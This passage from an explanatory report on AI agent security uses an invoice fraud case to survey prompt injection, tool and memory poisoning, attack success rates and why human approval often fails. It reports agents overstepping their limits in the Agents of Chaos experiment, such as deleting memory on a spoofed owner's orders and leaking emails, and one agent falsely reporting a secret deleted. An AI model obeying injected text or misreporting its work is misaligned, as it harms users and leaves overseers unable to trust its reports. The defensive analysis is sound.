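| Emails and web pages | Anyone | Whether text from outside can lead to a payment or a changed record |
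| Tool descriptions, plug-ins and tool responses | Whoever publishes or hosts the tool | Whether someone reads the descriptions before installation and after every update |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent has summarised | What the agent may write there, and which later runs read it |
| Other agents | Anyone who can influence those agents | Whether the payment agent looks up approvals itself |
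| Screen images | Anyone whose document or page appears on the screen | Whether scanned invoices reach the model as pictures |
| Long sessions | Anyone who contributed earlier in the session | Whether each invoice starts with a fresh context |

On the test system, the reviewer can confirm that a route is open by placing a harmless request in it, such as one to include a particular word in the final report. If the word appears, text from that source can steer the agent. If it doesn't, the reviewer has learned little, since an attacker can try many other wordings.

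Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like documentation. The scaffolding puts them in the context to tell the model what each tool does, so the tool's publisher can address the model directly. Many agents connect to tools through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) reports that the security vendor Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description). Of the flagged "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents, 26% did, and 44% directed agents to send data out. These percentages cover only flagged components, so they don't measure how common poisoned tools are overall.

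Reading a tool's description once may not be enough, because the publisher can change the tool later. The publisher of an email tool called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding a line of code that leaked data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026). The wholesaler can avoid this by keeping each tool at a version it has reviewed. But Ox Security also found that 67% of the servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where a customer can't verify which code is running.

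An attacker can also imitate the user without writing any text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security attacked Claude for Chrome, an agent that works inside a web browser. The user can start any of nine built-in tasks with a click, but the software did not check that the click came from the user, so another browser extension could forge one and make the agent read the user's email, documents and calendar. Better resistance to hostile text would not have helped, because the agent was carrying out a legitimate task that its user had never requested.

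### Microsoft's taxonomy

Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. The team based it on attacks against Microsoft's agents, reviews by other teams in the company and interviews with outside practitioners. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as an attacker changing the agent's goal, from safety failures, such as the agent serving some users worse than others. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

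In the accompanying case study, an attacker corrupts an agent's memory, then uses the corrupted memory to extract data. Microsoft calls memory poisoning "particularly insidious" because an agent can store a malicious instruction, recall it later and carry it out if nothing checks the meaning of what goes into memory. It suggests requiring outside validation for every memory update, limiting which components can access the memory, and controlling the format of what the agent stores. The wholesaler can easily do the last of these by restricting the agent's notes to an order number, a date and a status from a fixed list, which leaves no room for a claim that a supplier has changed banks.

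In June 2026, after a year of attacks on deployed agents, the team added seven categories. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* explains them. Five concern routes in the table above:

- Supply chain compromise covers plug-ins, prompt templates and tools from outside suppliers that carry hostile instructions in plain language. The code itself can be unchanged, so a scan for malicious code finds nothing.
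- MCP and plug-in abuse covers weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents to tools. For instance, a malicious server can override how the agent uses a trusted one.
- Inter-agent trust escalation occurs when a compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions, and the agent directing the work does not verify the claim.
- Visual attacks target agents that operate a screen. The attacker may use text too small for people to read, or place a button outside the visible area.
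- Session context contamination means adding material early in a session that biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong.

The other two concern what an attacker gains. In goal hijacking, instructions that look like part of the task change the agent's final goal without taking over the whole agent. In capability disclosure, the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions or when it asks for approval. This is more serious for an agent than for a chatbot, because an attacker who learns that payments below £5,000 don't need a manager's approval can send an invoice for less than that amount.

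The team found that hostile content from outside sources was the most reliable way to compromise an agent, apart from bypassing human approval. Attackers often combined it with memory poisoning, which needs only one successful injection to affect later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks began with the agent disclosing details of its own design, often just because someone asked. Microsoft describes these patterns as frequent without publishing counts, so the findings help a reviewer decide what to test first but can't be used as probabilities.

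### The Agents of Chaos experiment

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes in more detail what happens when many people can talk to an agent. In February 2026, the team invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break a group of agents in a live laboratory system. The six named agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, a chat channel, files that served as memory, and its own virtual machine on which it could run any command. The agents could also edit their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but most of the attacks came from other people.

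Many of these attacks needed no hidden text, because the agents carried out most requests that didn't look harmful, whoever made them. One researcher complained of a lost email, said time was short, and asked an agent for a list of recent messages. It gave him details of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the contents of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number in one of its owner's emails. When the same person asked for the whole email, the agent supplied the text, including that number and a bank account number.

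Identity checks also failed inconsistently. A researcher changed his displayed name to that of an agent's owner. In the existing channel, the agent compared the underlying user ID and refused him. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no history of the earlier attempt, and the agent accepted the displayed name as proof of identity. On his instructions, it deleted its memory files and reassigned administrative access. The wholesaler can prevent this by having the scaffolding, rather than the model, determine who is a clerk.

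Some agents also reported success when they had failed. A researcher asked one to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting email, so after repeated requests it reset its local mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner found the email still in the online mailbox and had to reinstall the mail program. Anyone relying on the agent's report would have been wrong about whether the secret was deleted and whether the mail program still worked.

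Shapira and colleagues looked for concrete examples of vulnerability and did not try to estimate how often attacks succeed. Their setup was unusually exposed because they gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw does by default and let untrusted people reach them through chat, which OpenClaw advises against. Some attacks still failed. A company with tighter permissions should expect fewer agent failures of this kind, but one that lets strangers email its agent has opened at least one of the same channels.

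### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless you know how many attempts were allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance over 100 attempts is 63%. The wholesaler receives 500 invoices a day, so an attacker could make about 100 attempts by sending one email each working day for five months, without noticeably changing the volume.

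The most detailed published figures concern Anthropic's Claude models. Many come from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, some of which used an adaptive attacker that changes its approach when an attack fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for a model from late 2025. The table's figures for 2026 models come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and two VentureBeat articles.

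| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| | 10 | 33.6% | |
| | 100 | 63% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| | 200 | 78.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
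| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 1 | 2.09% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.5% | Schneier on Security |
| | 15 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| | 15 | 2.0% | |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
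| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |

An agent's resistance to hostile instructions depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in most cases. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well in coding than the older Opus 4.6, but that may only be because it faced stronger attacks. The wholesaler should therefore look for a test result from a setting like its own. It also has some reason to let the agent read invoices as text instead of clicking through suppliers' websites.

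If attempts were independent, a 4.7% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but the measured figure for Opus 4.5 was 63%. One likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. For example, an attack that always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the others has an average success rate of 1%, and repeating it doesn't raise that rate. Repeated attempts may also be near copies of one another. Assuming independence can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

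No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive, especially since VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse in a browser than in coding before safeguards took effect. But this doesn't prove immunity. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, a true success rate of up to 2.3% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose scenarios at random, so their success rate could be higher.

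Newer models have mostly kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 remained less resistant than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a screen. Test results may also become harder to apply to real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two Claude models released in November more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

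### Attacks outside laboratories

Attackers have already placed instructions for agents on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two searches for such text, published separately in April 2026 by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Some of the instructions there were jokes or harmless requests, while others were meant to steal access keys or delete files. Forcepoint found a page with complete details for a PayPal transaction, addressed to agents that can make payments. The people who wrote such text often hid it from human readers by shrinking it to a single pixel or making it almost transparent.

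Google measured a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tooling. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents. These findings are about attempts. Hostile text on a page does harm only if an agent reads it and complies, and the number of agents that have done so is unknown.

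Hostile instructions can come from a trusted supplier. In December 2026, a developer was running ordinary queries through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the service began returning error messages containing requests for AI agents to disclose the user's login name and internet address, the agent's instructions and the list of tools it could use. Alibaba Cloud described the messages as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending them. The developer handed over nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The messages came from the genuine service over a properly certified connection, so a reviewer who had approved Alibaba Cloud as a supplier would have had no reason to expect them.

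### Defences and what they cost

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its browser agent. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent, rewarding it for success. The attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises the injection several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work. In one such attack, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

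Training an agent on example attacks barely reduces its usefulness, since it can still do everything it did before. But the training can't cover every attack, because nobody can list them all in advance. More examples don't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

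Input filters examine text before it reaches the model. A filter that blocks known phrases is easy to evade because, as David C points out, an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. A filter built on a small language model does better, but an attacker can disguise an instruction as a puzzle that only the agent's larger model can solve. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* adds that a filter as capable as the agent's own model makes every request slower and more expensive. At the wholesaler, a filter strict enough to stop the forged email would also stop every email from a supplier that really has changed banks, and clerks would have to handle those by hand.

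A third approach separates trusted from untrusted data in the software around the model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published an early design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values such as an amount or an account number. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and applies fixed rules before every tool call. An email can therefore supply a value but cannot add a step to the plan. Microsoft's FIDES also uses fixed rules to control the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

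When the plan includes updating bank details, this approach protects the wholesaler only if somebody has written a rule forbidding account numbers that come from emails. Without that rule, the software will treat the forged account number as a value for that step and store it. Fixing the plan in advance also makes the agent less flexible. When a supplier asks to split one invoice across two orders, the plan has no step for it, and a clerk has to take over.

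The remaining defences limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted material. David C describes a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes information from that person. A supplier can submit an invoice and ask about its progress, so an agent reading the supplier's email could do only those two things. It could not schedule a payment, which is the main reason for having the agent. The Record reports that the proposal's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

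Willison also warns of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a single injected instruction can make the agent find sensitive data and send it to the attacker. Help Net Security explains that Meta's Rule of Two lets an agent have any two of these without human approval but requires a person's involvement for all three. The wholesaler's agent has all three, since it reads contracts, accepts email from strangers and can reply to them. An attacker could use it to learn a competitor's prices. The wholesaler could remove the third element by letting the agent write only to addresses already on file, but clerks would then have to answer every new supplier.

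However, removing outside communication would not have prevented the £6,200 loss, because that attack worked by changing a record and stole no data. A reviewer who uses the Rule of Two should therefore count the power to change records or move money alongside the power to send messages. Requiring approval is a weaker limit than removing a power, because people can approve the wrong thing.

Users can reduce the risk with little effort by giving an agent narrower tasks. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because that freedom makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. It also recommends keeping the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need for the task.

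### Whether injection can be solved

David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because training, filters and labels all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on language models, which have no such distinction. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the task. OpenAI has a commercial interest in being more optimistic, but it also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compares the problem to scams against people, which persist even as potential victims and their banks get better at resisting them.

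The best counterargument is that models are improving quickly. On the same benchmark, with 15 attempts, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and The Decoder suggested that the newer model might have solved the problem in browsers. The weakness can become manageable without disappearing, because attackers have limited time and many will turn to easier targets if success becomes rare enough.

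The acceptable success rate for injection attacks depends on what the agent can do. PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk", which is reasonable for an agent that makes payments. The same rate might be acceptable for an agent that only summarises public web pages. Nobody has shown that a model will resist every injection, and falling attack success rates alone can't show it.

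A deployer can rule out particular outcomes without waiting for such a model. If the supplier database rejects any new account number that a clerk hasn't confirmed by phone, the agent can't redirect a payment by changing the record, whatever an attacker writes. The attacker could still send an invoice for goods that never arrived, or persuade the agent to pay a genuine invoice twice. The wholesaler needs a similar rule for each of these, and some will be harder to write than the one for bank details.

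## Why users miss a malfunction and what they can check

Many safeguards depend on a person reading a report, approving a request or looking over a finished document. For example, a rule that holds every new account number until a clerk confirms it by phone works only if the clerk makes the call. The wholesaler's clerks knew enough to stop the £6,200 payment, yet they took 30 days to recognise the malfunction. Training helps with only some of the reasons people miss malfunctions.

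### Judging work you could not do yourself

People who delegate a task because they can't do it often can't judge the result either. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skill helps. In the experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two more. In the other two, it had a "silent defect", an error that passed those checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

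Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The share rose with programming skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. Only six participants rated themselves beginners and seven rated themselves advanced, so these percentages are rough. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better than the rest.

Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 of those, they used a generic check, such as asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they failed to recognise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the task would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance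 should be zero.

In 34 of 43 cases where a silent defect remained, participants still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager therefore learns little by asking a clerk whether an invoice is fine, and more by asking what the clerk compared it with and what a wrong invoice would have looked like.

### Failures without an error message

Ordinary software often stops and displays an error when it fails, but agents frequently do not. *MAESTRO* ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and classified 75.17% of the failures as silent. In these cases, the system returned a plausible but unusable response, and someone had to inspect it to notice the failure.

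| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or insufficiently detailed output | 47.61% |
| Wrong fact or name | 27.66% |
| Empty answer | 15.96% |
| Software exception | 6.38% |
| Timeout | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

Exceptions and timeouts, which would normally alert a technician, made up only about 8% of failures. These figures are shares of failures, not of all runs, so they don't mean that three quarters of the agents' work was wrong. The models were also small and are now old. The type of failure varied with the model. GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete but false answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain. A deployer who switches models may therefore find failures harder to see, even if they become rarer.

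*MAESTRO* used a language model to classify the failures, then gave three other models the final responses, the correct answers and the same definitions. These judges often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed on how it had failed. In one case, a system replied that its tools could not determine a politician's country, which one judge classified as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. The totals suggest that *MAESTRO* counts wrong facts as silent failures but not empty answers, so the 75.17% figure depends partly on the choice of judge.

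The three judges also struggled to identify crashes and timeouts because they couldn't see what had happened during the run. If a system repeated the right answer in an endless loop and never delivered it, a judge could mistake the run for a success.

At the wholesaler, the agent might read only the first page of a two-page invoice and pay that page's subtotal. Every tool call would succeed, and the payment system would return its usual confirmation.

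### False reports and altered documents

The same model that does an agent's work also writes its report, so the report can be wrong in the same ways. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, for example, an agent reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in the mailbox. Such cases show that false reports of success happen, but not how often. A deployer can estimate the rate for its own agent by comparing a batch of reports with the records they describe.

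Silent changes to documents are easier to measure. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured them in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* by giving models pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For instance, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged the files back into one ledger in date order. If it made no mistakes, the result would match the original. The researchers tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, with ten such round trips, or 20 edits, for each set of documents.

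After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 models had corrupted an average of 50%. These percentages come from scoring rules for each field that give more weight to changes in meaning than to changes in wording.

About 80% of the total damage came from a few round trips in which the models lost at least 10 percentage points. On some others, they reproduced the documents almost perfectly. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. Altered content is harder to notice, because a ledger with one wrong amount still has the right number of lines.

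A short trial can also be misleading. After two edits, GPT-5 scored 91.5% and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%, but after 20 edits their scores fell to 48.3% and 64.1%. A manager who carefully checks only the first few results could miss most of the damage.

These tests were harsher than most invoice work because the models repeatedly restructured whole documents. Giving four of the models basic tools made their results slightly worse, but Laban and colleagues did not test the best agent software. Newer models have appeared since the study, and the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months before it, so 25% is not a reliable estimate for a current agent. The wholesaler can still avoid much of the risk by having the agent change one field of a supplier's record at a time, never rewrite the whole list, and keep the original.

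### Checking less when the system usually works

People paid less attention to reliable machines long before language models existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research on automation complacency, which is monitoring a system less because it is usually reliable, and the related tendency of automation bias, which is accepting a system's recommendation instead of looking for independent evidence.

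Users of AI describe a similar experience. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users before their experiment. One had checked the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that their programming skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. The wholesaler's clerks could lose skill too if they read reports for a year without matching an invoice themselves.

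Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Once in each session, an approval prompt showed the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

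Anthropic had an interest in this result because it used it to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. That might explain the low overall rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell during a session. The fall may partly reflect differences between testers who saw 50 prompts and those who saw fewer.

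A visible failure can make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had six people, so the result is only suggestive. After participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, while their confidence barely changed. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

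Checking an agent's work less closely is often sensible, because redoing all of it would defeat the purpose of delegating. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes how they watch an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. But an agent's good record on ordinary invoices is poor evidence of how it will handle forged ones.

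### Instructions that only the agent sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack much like the wholesaler's. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user could spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

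Opening the original document doesn't always help, since attackers can hide text from human readers. If a clerk suspects a PDF invoice, copying all its text into a plain text editor will often reveal hidden text, though not words inside an image. In some of Microsoft's tests, nobody had a chance to check because, after someone had started the agent, a hostile input led to stolen data or access to other systems without any further human involvement.

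The note was plainly visible in the packaging supplier's email, but the clerks never opened the email because the agent was supposed to read it for them.

### Harm that appears only across many cases

Some malfunctions cannot be detected by checking a single case. Suppose the wholesaler's agent misreads a common layout and adds a £4 delivery charge to one invoice in ten. This costs £200 a day, or £4,400 over 22 working days, but a £4 delivery charge looks normal to anyone checking one invoice. The error shows up only when someone compares this month's total delivery charges with last month's.

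Or the agent might set aside scanned invoices more often than typed ones, so small suppliers wait ten days longer for their money. Each delay would have a plausible explanation, and each supplier would know only about its own invoices. Someone would have to group payment times by supplier to see the pattern.

Attackers can exploit this. Microsoft's red team found that escalating in small steps was highly effective and hard to detect, because no single step looked clearly wrong. Detecting the attack required examining the agent's behaviour over the whole session, which most of the systems the team tested could not do.

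### Approval prompts

An approval prompt requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's figure for August 2026 was 97%. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. But when Claude presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. They may have read the plans more carefully, or found more in them to disagree with.

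Many users switch off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users did not want to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

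Bypassing human approval was the failure that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently. Sometimes the team wore people down with approval requests. Where the model controlled when to trigger those requests, the team manipulated it into skipping them. The team also split harmful actions into steps that seemed too small to review. At the wholesaler, an attacker could get around the £5,000 approval limit by splitting a false £12,000 invoice into three of £4,000.

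Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved actions one at a time, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

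The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the group that approved each action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked. The agent carried out 148 excessive actions, and users had personally approved 133 of them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why this one did worst. Still, it gives the wholesaler a reason to forbid the agent to change a bank account based on an email, since a rule to ask first leaves the decision to a busy clerk.

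What an approval prompt shows also affects whether users notice a malfunction. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
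| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests with each change to the prompts, and most of the drop came when the prompts gained information. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is less certain. The adjusted estimate was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

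People can still add some protection by overseeing an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites with manipulative designs, completing some tasks alone and others while overseeing an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

Carefully approving 500 invoices at 33 seconds each would take a clerk more than four and a half hours a day, so the wholesaler can't require approval for everything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated different approval policies under assumed levels of fatigue and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

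Microsoft recommends requiring more approval for actions that are harder to undo or could do more damage. The wholesaler's agent could read orders without asking. One clerk could approve a payment that the wholesaler can still cancel, while a new bank account would need a phone call and a second person's approval. Microsoft also recommends watching for unusual numbers of requests, breaking combined actions into their parts, and using fixed rules to decide when the agent must ask. Telling the model to ask is not enough. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when told to.

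The text of the prompt should come from the tool call itself, because a compromised agent can describe a harmful action in harmless words. Anthropic applies the same principle in its automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations.

For the packaging supplier, a prompt based on the agent's own description might read "Update supplier record?" A better one would read: "Replace the account used for this supplier since 2021 with a new one. Source: an email from an address not on file. Friday's payment of £6,200 will go to the new account." The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports showing this kind of information. Scaling approval to the risk is sensible, but Microsoft doesn't report how much this reduces successful attacks.

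### Checks a non-expert can make

A person who understands neither the model nor the scaffolding can still compare the agent's work with records that the agent did not write and cannot edit. Only the last of these checks needs technical knowledge, and the wholesaler can hire an accountant to do it.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number and total of the week's payments in the agent's reports with the bank statement | Missing, duplicated or altered payments | A correct amount sent to the wrong account |
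| Compare every account paid with a list saved before the agent was installed | Redirected payments | Payment to a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived |
| Telephone the supplier about any change of bank details | A change the supplier never requested | A dishonest employee at the supplier |
| Open the original invoice, order and delivery note | Altered amounts and undelivered goods | Errors in invoices that nobody chose to open |
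| Pay an accountant to review a sample | Frequent errors that clerks don't recognise | Rare errors outside the sample |

Comparing totals would not have revealed the £6,200 fraud, because the reported amount matched the amount that left the bank. Someone also has to compare the account numbers. A clerk can do this in a spreadsheet by listing every account that appears for the first time that week.

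The clerk should call the supplier on the phone number in the signed contract, because the email requesting the change may give the attacker's number, and the agent may have copied that number into the supplier's record. The clerk should also ask the supplier to read out the account number, since a supplier who hears an account number first may just agree with it.

To check the source documents, the clerk should open the original email in the mailbox and confirm delivery with the warehouse rather than rely on the agent's summary.

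The accountant needs a larger sample when errors are rarer. The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance of finding at least one error in *n* random invoices. Here *p* is the share of invoices that are wrong multiplied by the share of errors the accountant notices. If 1% of invoices are wrong and the accountant notices every error, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. If the accountant notices only 57%, the rate for advanced programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the chance falls to 82%, and the accountant needs a sample of about 525 to get back to 95%. The rate for accountants may well be different.

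Random samples are poor at finding a single fraud. If one of 11,000 invoices is fraudulent, a random sample of 300 has less than a 3% chance of including it. The wholesaler should therefore check every change of bank details and use the sample to look for common errors.

The accountant should work out the correct payment from the source documents before seeing what the agent paid. The manager can also add ten invoices with known mistakes to the sample to measure how many the accountant notices, keeping a separate list of them so that nobody pays them. If the accountant finds only three of the ten, the wholesaler needs a larger sample or a more careful review before it can rely on a finding of no errors.

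## Choosing what to log

An accountant who finds that an AI agent made a wrong payment has to work out how it happened. The bank statement shows only the payment, and the agent's report can omit the step that went wrong. The accountant therefore needs the activity log, which stores the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes of state. The deployer must decide in advance what to log, because nobody can recover an entry that the software never wrote.

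### Questions a log must answer

After a suspicious payment, the wholesaler will want to know what the agent read, what it did and on whose authority, and what changed as a result. The wholesaler will also need to know which version of the agent was running, because someone may have modified it since then.

| Question | Fields to record | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | The source and text of each input, the result of each tool call, and every memory entry it read | The email with its sender's full address, and the invoice |
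| What did it do? | Each tool call with its arguments and time, and any sub-agent (a further agent it started to do part of the task) | The call that replaced the account number |
| With whose authority? | The request that started the run, the agent's permissions at that moment, the rule that allowed the call, and the name of anyone who approved it | A standing instruction to keep supplier details current, and no approval |
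| What changed? | The old and new value of every database record or memory entry | Both account numbers |
| Which system was running? | Identifiers for the run and the agent, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools | The prompt in use that Monday |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a similar list and specifies that the log should record the authority in force at the time of each call. The wholesaler withdrew the agent's permission to edit bank details as soon as it understood the fraud, so anyone who checked the agent's current permissions that afternoon would have concluded that it could not have made the change.

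*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends logging rejected requests as well as accepted ones, along with permission checks, newly installed skills and every use of a password or key. A rejected request changes nothing in the supplier database, but it may be the first sign that someone is trying to misuse the agent.

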